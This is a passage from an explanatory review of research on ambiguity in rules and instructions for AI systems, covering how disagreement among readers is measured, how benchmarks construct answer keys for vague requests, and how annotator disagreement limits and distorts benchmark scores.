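| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
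| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but the first three revisions achieve them partly by making the rules less strict. Readers could disagree about whether a pasta recipe "opposes" torture, as the old rule required, but it plainly satisfies the new rule because it does not promote torture. The twelve "readers" were also one model with twelve sets of instructions, which may agree more easily than different models or different people would.

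Seven people checked whether the new wordings had kept the old meaning, scoring each as 1 for mostly kept, −1 for significantly changed and 0 for unsure. Most of them accepted the revisions in the table. They compared only the wordings and did not apply the rules to conversations. Their check was still useful because a simpler version of the method had turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for at least one original "safety-promoting song or rhyme", which they scored −0.86 on average. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend human review. They also acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the author of a rule intended.

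### When rules conflict

Clear rules can still fail to settle a case, because they may conflict. Suppose Ana's agent has three principles: finish the task, keep the reply short and avoid irreversible steps. Deleting the files at once does better on the first two, and sending her a list does better on the third. Counting the principles favours deletion by two to one, but a judge who cares most about avoiding irreversible steps will prefer the list. Nothing in the principles determines whether to count them or give one priority.

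Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much a verdict depends on the method used to apply written principles, which they call an "executor". They had language models infer short principles from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, then used the principles to predict people's choices on other pairs. One executor was a model that read the list of principles and chose an answer. Another had a model vote on each principle separately and counted the votes. With the same principles, the two executors chose the same answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices.

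The researchers then discarded weak principles and rewrote vague ones, which raised agreement to 78%. The vote count's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, while the accuracy of the model that read the whole list rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Both methods still got about a third of the choices wrong. Some of those errors must come from the principles, which the models had only guessed from the choices, and some from people's inconsistency.

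Models also disagreed about single principles. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. One model asked repeatedly agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. As with Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers, this inconsistency explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. People made the original choices in Clifford and colleagues' study, but only models read the principles, so the study cannot show how often two people would apply the same list differently.

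### Unsure readers and divided readers

Legal scholars have studied human readers of rules for much longer. *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, a 2010 paper on statutes by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, examines what "ambiguous" means in law. According to the abstract reproduced in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), a reader who calls a statute ambiguous may mean that they are unsure what it means, or that people in general would disagree about it, however certain each of them is. The three scholars think this difference matters a great deal in practice.

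The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. When people apply statutes to simple cases, they struggle to separate what the words mean from what they would like the law to be. Asking them how an ordinary reader would take the text helps to produce answers that differ from their own preferences. A tester could likewise ask annotators what most people would understand by "clean up the old files". That might remove some personal taste from the labels, but it would also move the answer key towards the average reading and away from Ana's.

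The legal writer Bryan Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, argues that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity. American courts usually call a provision ambiguous if it allows more than one reasonable interpretation. On this view, a tester cannot tell whether a rule is ambiguous just by counting how many people chose each reading, because someone also has to decide whether the minority's reading is reasonable.

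### How DELTA scores a rule

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, do count votes, but their measure, DELTA, keeps unsure readers apart from divided ones. It works as follows:

1. Choose a rule, a set of concrete cases and a group of raters.
2. Ask each rater two questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it?
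3. Give the rater's verdict a value of 1 for "permits, doesn't prohibit", 0 for "prohibits, doesn't permit", and 0.5 if the two answers are both yes or both no.
4. Average the raters' values to get x, the share of positive verdicts, and calculate the disagreement on that case as 4x(1 − x).
5. Average the disagreement over all the cases.

The formula comes from the chance that two verdicts drawn at random will conflict, which is 2x(1 − x). That chance is at most one half, so doubling it gives a score between 0 and 1. The score for a case then splits exactly into two parts:

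4x(1 − x) = 4 × (average of v(1 − v)) + 4 × (variance of v)

Here v is one rater's value. The first part measures the raters' own indecision, since v(1 − v) is 0 for a rater who gives a definite verdict and 0.25 for a rater at 0.5. The second part measures how much the raters differ from each other.

Suppose Ana's company has a rule that agents may tidy folders but must not lose anything important, and the case is an agent that deletes the second draft of a letter once a third exists. Of ten raters, five think that the rule permits this, three think that it prohibits it and two are undecided. Then x is (5 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.6, and the score is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. The two undecided raters contribute 4 × (2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.20. The variance of the ten values is 0.19, so differences between raters contribute the other 0.76. Other groups of ten would score like this:

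| Verdicts of ten raters | x | Score | From indecision | From differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 permit, 3 prohibit, 2 undecided | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 10 undecided | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 permit, 5 prohibit | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 permit, 1 prohibits | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The second and third groups have the same total score, although they are opposites in Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani's terms. Ana's company would therefore be unable to tell from the total alone whether its staff were all puzzled by the rule or were confidently following two different versions of it.

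An answer counts as 0.5 when the rater is undecided, but also when the rater is certain that the rule has nothing to do with the case and so answers that the rule neither permits nor prohibits it. If every rater gives that answer, the case gets the maximum ambiguity score. A clear rule about parking would therefore count as completely ambiguous when applied to a case about deleting files. Dong and colleagues advise choosing realistic cases that could provoke debate, so the result depends heavily on how well somebody chooses them.

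### How well do simulated raters match people?

Dong and colleagues mostly used language models in place of human raters. One model generated stakeholders with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and another gave verdicts in their roles. To check this method, the researchers ran the same kind of survey with people. They wrote 20 possible university policies on speech, from platitudes about a welcoming environment to one based on the legal test for incitement, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Three hundred American adults, balanced between Democrats, Republicans and independents, each judged all the cases under two of the policies, so each policy had 30 raters.

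The human and simulated rankings of the policies had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation. Dong and colleagues call this moderate, and it means that one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. A model that simply rated how ambiguous each policy looked did much worse, as did a score based on how concrete the words were, so imagining specific cases and readers evidently helps. The result comes from 20 policies on one subject in one country, and political party was the only difference of viewpoint that the researchers balanced. A company could reasonably use the simulated scores to find rules that need a second look, but it would still need to ask people before concluding that a rule was clear.

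The survey tested whether models can stand in for people within DELTA, but not whether rules with high scores cause trouble when somebody enforces them. Dong and colleagues leave that for future work, but they describe a study that made a similar check with a different measure. Hall and Paschal (2026) had language models score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and sometimes dispute whether an event has happened. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that did not, the scores identified the disputed one about 75% of the time. This evidence comes from real disputes, though the researchers had to design the scoring guide specifically for such contracts.

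## How do tests of ambiguity decide what counts as correct?

Test designers need an answer key even when people disagree about how to read a rule or a request. They have found several ways to get one for ambiguous or underspecified instructions.

### Making clear instructions vague

One way is to take a clear instruction and deliberately make it less clear. *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) does this with a script that replaces one part of a precise command. In its example scene, a table holds three red, three yellow and three green blocks and one bowl of each colour. The script changes "two red blocks" to "a few red blocks", "on the yellow bowl" to "near the yellow bowl", and "red" to "crimson" or "cherry-colored". Every altered instruction counts as ambiguous, and a model succeeds if it recognises the instruction as ambiguous.

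This key needs no annotators, and the designers know exactly which words they changed. But a less precise word doesn't always make an instruction ambiguous. Only the red blocks on that table could be called crimson. The script also replaces "block" with "cube", and nothing else on the table has that shape. Most people would pick up a "crimson cube" without hesitating, so in these cases the key marks a model wrong for understanding the instruction. Gemma2-9B, the best single model in the test, recognised 85% of the vague quantities and positions but only 70% of the changes to an object's name or colour, and it may have read some of the instructions it missed correctly.

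The models were also judged only on altered instructions, so a program that answered everything with a question would have scored 100%. When Mistral-7B led a debate with two other models, its success rate rose from 28.3% to 76.7%. The debate may have helped it find real ambiguities, or three models may be more likely than one to raise some objection. Running the debates on the clear version of each instruction, which the script had already produced, would have helped show which explanation was right.

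In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) checked ClearVQA, a larger dataset built on the same principle. Its designers took questions about pictures and had a language model remove or blur information to make the questions ambiguous. A student of computational linguistics went through 1,928 of these questions with their pictures and judged about 52% ambiguous and 33% clear, was uncertain about 6%, and found the rest too poor to judge. For example, "What is written on his hat?" stays clear if only one man in the picture is wearing a hat. These are only one student's judgments, but if they are roughly right, the designers mislabelled about a third of the questions.

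### Keeping only what annotators agree on

Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, had people check the labels. Their dataset, Ambi3D, contains 22,081 instructions for a robot in 703 indoor scenes. They call an instruction ambiguous if it forces the robot to either resort to "hazardous guesswork" or ask for clarification. Their motivating example is a surgeon who says "Pass me the vial" when the tray holds both a harmless extract and a lethal anaesthetic.

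A language model produced most of the instructions, either by turning people's questions about a scene into commands or by writing ambiguous commands on request. Experts wrote another 6,335 that look ambiguous but aren't, such as one about "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. Three trained annotators then judged each instruction against its scene, and Ding and colleagues kept it only if all three agreed on whether it was ambiguous. The final dataset has about as many clear instructions as ambiguous ones, so a model that always gives the same answer is right only about half the time.

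It is hard to argue with a key like this, but the filter removes the instructions that people do argue about. Suppose a tester collects 100 instructions, of which 40 are plainly clear and 40 plainly ambiguous, and annotators always label these correctly. The other 20 are borderline, like "clean up the old files", and each annotator is as likely to call them ambiguous as clear. Three annotators will agree on a borderline instruction 25% of the time (1/8 for three votes of "ambiguous" plus 1/8 for three votes of "clear"). So about five of the 20 survive, and the test shrinks to 85 items. Scores then change like this:

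| Who takes the test | Accuracy on plain items | Accuracy on borderline items | Score on all 100, by majority label | Score on the 85 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 92% |
| Model B | 85% | 50% | 78% | 83% |
| A fourth annotator | 100% | 50% | 90% | 97% |

Nobody can expect to score above 50% on the borderline items, because their labels are as random as coin tosses. Removing the items on which annotators disagreed therefore raises every score by five to seven points, without any improvement in ability. The five borderline items that remain look as certain as the rest of the answer key, but the annotators agreed on them by chance. With five annotators instead of three, only about one borderline item would remain.

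The filter also hides differences between models. One model might ask Ana before it touches her files while another deletes them at once, but that difference could affect at most five items in 85. A high score on Ambi3D therefore shows that a model can separate cases that three trained people found easy to classify. It shows little about what the model does when some people would want it to ask a question and others would find the question annoying.

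Tests of coding agents often have similar filters. In SWE-Bench, agents try to fix real problems that people have reported in published software. According to *Ambig-SWE* (2025), the SWE-Bench Verified version leaves out underspecified reports. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements to make its specifications unambiguous. *RealClawBench* (2026) takes its tasks from people's real sessions with an agent, but only those "with recoverable intent". These choices are sensible for measuring programming skill, but they mean an agent can do very well without ever meeting a request like Ana's.

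### Accepting several answers

A tester can also keep the ambiguous item and accept more than one answer. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) did this for 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. One person asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so the answer key contains both dates, each with a rewritten question that has only that answer.

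For each test question, two workers separately searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and wrote the rewrites. A third worker, who had access to the pages the first two had viewed, then checked both lists and could approve them or combine their valid answers. Min and colleagues skipped this check for the 37% of questions where the first two workers' answers matched exactly. More than half of the test questions ended up with several answers.

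The scoring rule, called F1, balances two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's answers that appear in the key, and recall is the share of the key's answers that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the film question, a model that gives only the cinema date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that gives both dates scores 1. If it adds a wrong third date, its precision falls to 0.67 and its F1 to 0.8.

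A stricter version also scores each rewrite by the words the model added and deleted. In the answer key for "Who made the play The Crucible?", "made" becomes "wrote". A model that adds "in 2012" gets no credit, which seems fair. But a model that changes "made" to "authored" gets only half the credit, though the two rewrites mean the same thing.

People agreed more when they checked answers than when they came up with their own. When Min and colleagues scored the first two workers' answers against each other, the average F1 was only 60.8%. When they compared co-authors with workers on a sample of 50 checks, it was 89.0%. They conclude that people mostly agree on which answers are valid. That is probably right for answers that somebody has already found, but judging by the lower figure, one person's list will often be incomplete. Elazar and colleagues' readers similarly settled on one scenario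 and missed the other. If all three workers miss a valid answer, a model that gives it loses precision. The accepted answers can also go out of date. For questions such as when the "new" season of a series comes out, workers listed up to three recent seasons before January 2018, so a model that names the latest season today is marked wrong.

The key also treats all its answers as equally plausible. Most people who ask when a film came out presumably want the date it reached cinemas, but nobody asked the person who typed the question which date they meant. AmbiEnt's label sets have the same limitation.

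Even with a complete list of answers, testers can disagree about whether a question is ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" isn't, because the peak, the state and the country all correctly describe one place. They relabelled 206 AmbigQA questions as unambiguous that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous. A model that asks for clarification about the pine tree would therefore be marked correct under the earlier labels but incorrect under the new ones.

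Lee and colleagues' rule works well for facts but less well for instructions. They class "How should I organize my desk?" as unambiguous because different pieces of advice can all be good, but an agent that has to tidy the desk can't follow all of them at once. Their distinction still affects current results because researchers continue to test methods for detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA and AmbiEnt. One example is *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026).

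### Scoring the kind of reply

Some testers score how a model handles ambiguity instead of deciding which reading is correct. Riedler and colleagues used two sets of questions about pictures, ClearVQA and AQuA. If a ClearVQA question is ambiguous, such as "What color is her hair?" when the picture shows several women, the model should ask which one the user means. If an AQuA question is ambiguous, the model should answer separately for each person or object the question could be about. If a question is clear, the model should do neither.

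A language model judged whether each reply was of the right kind. To check its judgments, two people independently labelled 100 replies from each set. They agreed with each other on 97% of the ClearVQA replies (kappa 0.93) and 91% of the AQuA replies (kappa 0.80), and the model judge agreed with each of them about 90% of the time. This is far higher agreement than in most studies of interpretation, but the two people had an easier question to answer. They saw the user's question and the model's reply, which is enough to tell whether the model asked for clarification. Whether it needed to ask depends on the picture. For ClearVQA, the student who had sorted the questions alone decided that part of the answer key, and Riedler and colleagues discarded the 300 questions that the student found uncertain or poor. The 97% agreement therefore does not measure how many people would have sorted the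 questions in the same way.

People can easily agree that an agent asked a question but disagree about whether it should have. Suppose two annotators agree about the wording of Ana's instruction, and both think there is a 30% chance that she doesn't want her files deleted. One considers losing the files 50 times as bad as having to answer a question. Deleting without asking is then, on average, 0.3 × 50 = 15 times as bad as asking, so the agent should ask. The other assumes that deleted files go to the recycle bin and that restoring them is only twice as much trouble as answering. Deleting without asking is then, on average, only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 times as bad as asking, so the agent should delete the files without asking.

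*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives a hint that agreement is higher on what an AI did than on whether it was appropriate. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the AI asked a clarifying question but only 0.35 for whether a hedge was appropriate. The contrast isn't clean, though, because kappa was just 0.22 for whether the AI had stated its interpretation, which is also a matter of description.

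Riedler and colleagues tested models on clear questions as well as ambiguous ones, which made a large difference to their results. They told three models how to handle ambiguity and adjusted the models' internal activations to encourage the desired kind of reply. The models gave that kind of reply to 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also to 66.3% of clear ones. When a classifier first predicted whether the question was ambiguous, the rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%. A test with only ambiguous items, like the one with the blocks, would have ranked the first method higher.

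A reply can be the right kind and still be a bad one. For 50 ambiguous AQuA questions, a person checked the models' answers against the pictures. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 answers correctly described several people or objects, while another 9 to 16 described several but got facts wrong. Asking questions can also make users less watchful. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study reported 30% of the planted errors after the assistant had asked questions, and 38% when it had simply answered.

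### Asking the person who gave the instruction

Ana knows better than any annotator what she wanted. *Online vs Offline* (2024) gives a reason not to replace her with outside judges. It compares ratings of empathetic chatbots by people who had talked to them with ratings by people who had only read the conversations. The outsiders' ratings did not match the participants', and the outsiders also agreed poorly with one another.

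Few tests of interpretation ask the requester to judge the result, and those that do are usually small. For *CLARA* (2026), six people asked three systems to tidy a desk, organise a floor and arrange a kitchen, and then rated whether the final image reflected their "original intention". A standard version of Gemini 2.0, which asked no questions, got lower ratings than the systems that did. But seeing a pleasing image may change what people remember wanting, so it would help to have them write down the intended result beforehand.

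In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024), a model assigned each participant's prompt to a category of intent, and the participant could accept the category or choose another. This tests whether the model can identify the kind of request, but not whether it can identify the details, such as which files the user wants deleted. It may also overstate the model's accuracy, because accepting a plausible category takes less effort than correcting it.

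Users' complaints are also evidence of what they meant. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that people using coding agents pushed back in nearly half of turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses developers' corrections in 20,574 real sessions as evidence that an agent went wrong. Its instructions for analysing a session require a quotation for every episode and forbid guessing at unstated intent. A developer's written statement that the agent did the wrong thing is good evidence. But this method misses developers who give up or never notice the mistake, and it can't always distinguish an agent's misreading from a developer's change of mind.

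*XYBench* (2026) covers cases where people ask for one thing because they wrongly think it will solve another problem. A model extracted both the stated and the intended request from discussions on Stack Overflow, a programming site, and two of the researchers checked 400 cases. The model inferred the intended request from other users' answers, so the answer key partly records what those users thought the asker needed.

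### Simulating the requester

Most benchmarks of agents use a program to play the requester. Their designers start with a complete request and hide part of it, because a naturally vague request has no complete version to compare the agent's work with. *Ambig-SWE* gives this reason for writing vague versions of complete software reports instead of using naturally vague ones.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model delete one or two pieces of information, such as which file to use, from complete tasks. The simulated user had the original text and answered only questions about the missing pieces. To find out whether a gap mattered, they ran agents on the shortened task several times. They called the gap critical if every run failed and benign if every run succeeded in the same way. They also removed cases in which the deletion had created a different but clear task. For example,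 deleting the age range from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users.

This replaces arguments about wording with an observable result, but it makes the answer key depend on the agents used in the trial runs. If an agent were better at guessing, some critical gaps would become benign even though the request hadn't changed. On 100 shortened tasks that required software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47%, and on 78% when it could ask questions. It had solved all the complete versions. How often agents asked also depended on what they were told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy.

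In Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench, agents that asked a question received no reply. The researchers estimated how much a reply would have helped by substituting the same agent's results on the complete version of the task. This assumes that users would supply everything missing, which real users may not do.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real requesters in *SWE-Clar* by using 100 software commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra read the recorded conversations between client and freelancer and listed the requirements, including some that nobody had stated. Two reviewers checked that the requests, questions and tests were consistent. Each agent under test questioned a simulated client. One copy of the agent then wrote the software, and another answered questions about the requirements.

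GPT-6 Astra scored highest of nine models, with 87.5% on the questions and 67% of its programs passing every test. Claude Opus 5 had 84.0% and 63%. Since GPT-6 Astra also worked out what the clients wanted, its way of interpreting requests may have given it an advantage over close competitors. In conversations where clients revealed some requirements later, an average of 69.2% of the requirements appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period. Clients may have formed some of the others only as they went along, as with the requests that Wen and colleagues studied, but the simulated client has them all from the start.

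*SWE-Together* (2026) has a similar problem. It splits a real user's recorded session into separate requests, and a simulated user makes those requests to a new agent. Some of the original requests were presumably reactions to what the first agent had done.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found a way to calculate whether a question is worth asking. Each of their 43 planning tasks has a measurable goal, such as the shortest total distance for a set of rides, and several hidden facts that only the person giving the task knows. For each fact, a solver calculates

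Δ = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact does not hold, loss if it does)

Here loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If one plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and there is no point in asking. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline matters, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not.

Suppose the agent handling Ana's request doesn't know whether she will need her old drafts. Deleting them has a loss of 0 if she won't and 1 if she will. Archiving them has a loss of 0.1 if she won't, because they still take up space, and 0 if she will. The worst case is 1 for deleting and 0.1 for archiving, so Δ is 0.1. The agent gains little by asking if it can archive the files. But these losses are invented, and Ana's request doesn't contain the numbers a solver would need.

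The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of only 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. The three models that regularly asked questions were only slightly more likely to learn a fact that mattered than a similar fact that didn't matter.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the requester in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies. The final plans were still about equally likely to be impossible (7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulated user). The study shows how people answer questions, but the participants read the facts from notes and the designers had already decided what the requests meant.

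### The designs compared

The largest tests in this table have no requester to consult, and the one whose requesters judged the results had six participants.

| Source of the key | Example | What a high score shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers make clear wording vague | Davila and colleagues: commands about blocks | The model notices the vague wording | Whether people would find the wording unclear |
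| Annotators agree unanimously | Ding and colleagues: 22,081 instructions | The model recognises undisputed cases | How it handles borderline cases |
| Annotators list acceptable answers | Min and colleagues: 14,042 questions | The model finds the answers that people found | Which answer the person wanted |
| Annotators label when to ask or list | Riedler and colleagues: 1,200 test questions | The model replies in the expected way | Whether others would expect the same, or whether the reply is true |
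| Designers hide part of a complete task | Pu and colleagues: 285 tasks; Tang and colleagues: 43 tasks | The model recovers or guesses what is missing | Whether real users leave out the same things |
| A model reconstructs the request from records | Li and colleagues: 100 commissions | The software fits the reconstruction | Whether the client would accept it |
| Requesters judge the result | *CLARA*: six people | The requesters think they got what they wanted | Whether they wanted it beforehand |

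If an agent responds to Ana's request only by asking what she means by "clean up", Davila and colleagues' method would give it full marks. AmbigQA's rule would give it no credit, because the agent gives no answer. Ding and colleagues' filter would remove her request from the test if even one annotator in three found it clear.

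## How does disagreement limit what a score can show?

Suppose a tester keeps Ana's request in a test and scores models by the annotators' labels. Six of the ten annotators chose deletion, three chose archiving and one chose sorting. No single reading agrees with all ten, so any model can lose points on this item, however well it understands English. The tester needs to know how many points no model could earn before treating the loss as a fault in the model.

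### The highest possible score

Let p_k be the share of annotators who choose reading k. If the tester compares the model's answer with that of one annotator picked at random, a model that chooses reading k matches with probability p_k. A model that varies its choice gets a weighted average of these probabilities, which can't exceed the largest of them. Therefore:

best expected score = the largest p_k

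For Ana's request, the best expected score is 0.6, which a model gets by always choosing deletion. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) states the same limit as the lowest possible error, which is 1 minus the largest share, and averages this error over all items to get the limit for a whole test.

A second annotator does worse. This person chooses reading k with probability p_k and then matches the first annotator with probability p_k, which gives

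second annotator's expected score = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

For Ana's request, the sum of the squares is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. This sum never exceeds the largest share, so a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other.

Many researchers have nevertheless treated agreement between annotators as the highest score a model could reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this by simulation. Two simulated annotators chose between two labels partly by chance, with odds that depended on the item, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.16, but the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. The model did better because it always gave the label it had learned was more likely, while the annotators sometimes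 gave the less likely one. It lost this advantage when the annotators relied heavily on information it didn't have. A model that "outperforms humans" on disputed items may therefore just be more consistent than one person.

Calculating the limit for a real test is harder, because the tester has to estimate the shares from a few labels. Suppose people split 60/40 on an item and three of them label it. All three will agree 28% of the time, and otherwise they will split two to one, so the larger observed share averages 76%. The tester would overestimate the best possible score by an average of 16 points. With five labels, the larger share still averages 70%.

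Inoshita estimated the share of one classifier's errors that no model could have avoided, using a dataset of texts labelled for emotion, with about 3.4 annotators per text. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The highest figure would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible score. Inoshita concludes more cautiously that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

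Readers of a published test often can't estimate, even roughly, how much disagreement limits its scores. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Most papers gave the number of labelled items, but many omitted agreement figures, especially when the labels were used to evaluate a model.

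### Taking the popular side

Suppose a test has 100 instructions. Everybody agrees on what 70 of them mean, but on each of the other 30, 60% of people choose one reading and 40% choose another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that such splits tend to recur with new annotators. The tester asks five people about each instruction and uses the majority reading as the correct answer.

On a split instruction, the key will record the less common reading if at least three of the five happen to choose it. The probability of this is

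10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317

The five votes therefore miss the true majority 31.7% of the time, or on nine or ten of the 30 split instructions. A model that gets all the clear instructions right and always takes the commoner reading of the others can expect 70 + 30 × 0.683 = 90.5 points. The table compares it with other readers who also get all the clear instructions right:

| Choice on the 30 split instructions | Scored against one random annotator | Scored against the majority of five | Scored against the majority of 101 |
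|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner reading | 88.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Commoner reading 60% of the time, like another annotator | 85.6% | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| Either reading at random | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Always the less common reading | 82.0% | 79.5% | 70.6% |

With an answer key based on five votes, a model that always chooses the more common reading scores 11 points higher than one that always chooses the other. Both models interpret the clear instructions correctly, and both choose readings that many people share. Adding annotators makes the key a more accurate record of the majority reading, but it widens the gap to 29 points. Removing every instruction on which people disagree would give all four readers 100%.

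Recognising the more common reading is usually a useful skill. If a model has to act without asking, it will satisfy more people by choosing what most of them mean. But testers who want to measure this skill should report it separately, because it differs from understanding clear instructions. A model also loses marks under the answer key when it has a good reason for taking the less common reading. For example, it might archive Ana's files because deleting them by mistake would be worse.

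The side a model takes may change with the wording of the prompt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels that 13 models gave under 64 prompts. For most models, the labels varied more between prompts on texts where people disagreed. Rewording the prompt could therefore change a model's score mainly by changing its labels on disputed items.

### Adding sampling error

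These are expected scores, and actual scores on a test of 100 instructions would vary around them. If the instructions are a random sample from a larger pool with the same mix, the 95% margin of error for the 11-point gap is about 10.5 points either way. The 5.5-point gap between always taking the more common reading and choosing at random has a margin of 7.5 points, so the tester could easily miss it. The tester would need about 190 instructions to reduce that margin to 5.5 points.

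Using more instructions reduces the margin of error but does not change the gap between the two models' scores. With 10,000 instructions, the tester would find an 11-point difference with a margin of about one point. This would be overwhelming evidence that the models differ, but no evidence that either understands instructions better.

The calculation also assumes that every label comes from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that most annotators label many items and that earlier calculations ignored this. If one of the five always reads "clean up" as deletion, that habit affects their label on every instruction with those words. The key then contains less independent information than it would if each label came from a different person, so the true margins are wider.

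### A hundred labels for each item

To see how this works in real data, a tester needs far more than five labels per item. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 464,500 labels for ChaosNLI, the dataset from which Jiang and de Marneffe later took many of their disputed pairs. They obtained 100 new labels for each of these items:

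- 1,514 pairs from SNLI, which is Bowman and colleagues' corpus of photo captions
- 1,599 pairs from MNLI, a later corpus with many kinds of text
- 1,532 items from αNLI, in which people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose the likelier of two explanations for what happened between them.

From SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original labels agreed. From αNLI, they used the entire development set, the part of the dataset that researchers use to check models during development.

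The researchers couldn't use ordinary agreement figures to detect careless work on disputed items, so they checked workers on easy ones. Workers had to answer five easy items correctly to start. About a tenth of their later items were also easy ones with known answers, and workers who scored below 75% on these could not continue. This should have removed people who misunderstood the task or clicked at random, but not those who had an unusual reading of a difficult pair.

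The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second describes her as listening to music. The old label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. More labels didn't always produce a clear majority. The new annotators split 50 to 50 on a pair whose first sentence describes a person gliding with a parachute and whose second describes the person as "falling to safety".

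These percentages apply only to the pairs chosen for low agreement. The changed labels amount to about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one. The true figures could be higher, because Nie and colleagues didn't relabel the other pairs. In a pilot, they collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed, and still found some disagreement. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) warns that patterns found in ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI pairs may look different in unselected data.

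### What the new key did to the scores

Nie and colleagues tested nine language models of the time on both keys. For comparison, they recruited another 100 annotators to label 200 items from each part and scored their majority label for each item as if it were a model's answer.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Best model, old key | Second crowd, old key | Best model, new key | Second crowd, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
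| SNLI | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.7% | 94% |
| MNLI | 67.4% | 66% | 63.5% | 86% |
| αNLI | 85.3% | 88.5% | 84.7% | 97% |

On the MNLI part, the best model scored about the same as people under the old answer key (0.67 against 0.66) but far below them under the new one (0.64 against 0.86). With only 200 items, the human scores have a margin of error of five to seven points, much smaller than the 22-point gap under the new key.

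This gap was not visible with the old key because that key was a poor record of what most people think. The old and new keys agree on only about 68% of MNLI items, so a model that predicted the new majority perfectly would have scored about 68% on the old key. The best model scored 67%. For SNLI, the figures are 75.0% and 74.9%. A researcher with only the old key could reasonably have concluded that models had no room left to improve.

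The 86% is a crowd's score, and a single person would probably not reach it. When people split 60/40, one person agrees with the true majority 60% of the time, but the majority of 100 people almost always does. The 22-point lead over the model is therefore the crowd's, not an ordinary reader's. The crowd's score shows that the most common label on most of these pairs is repeatable and that the models often failed to predict it.

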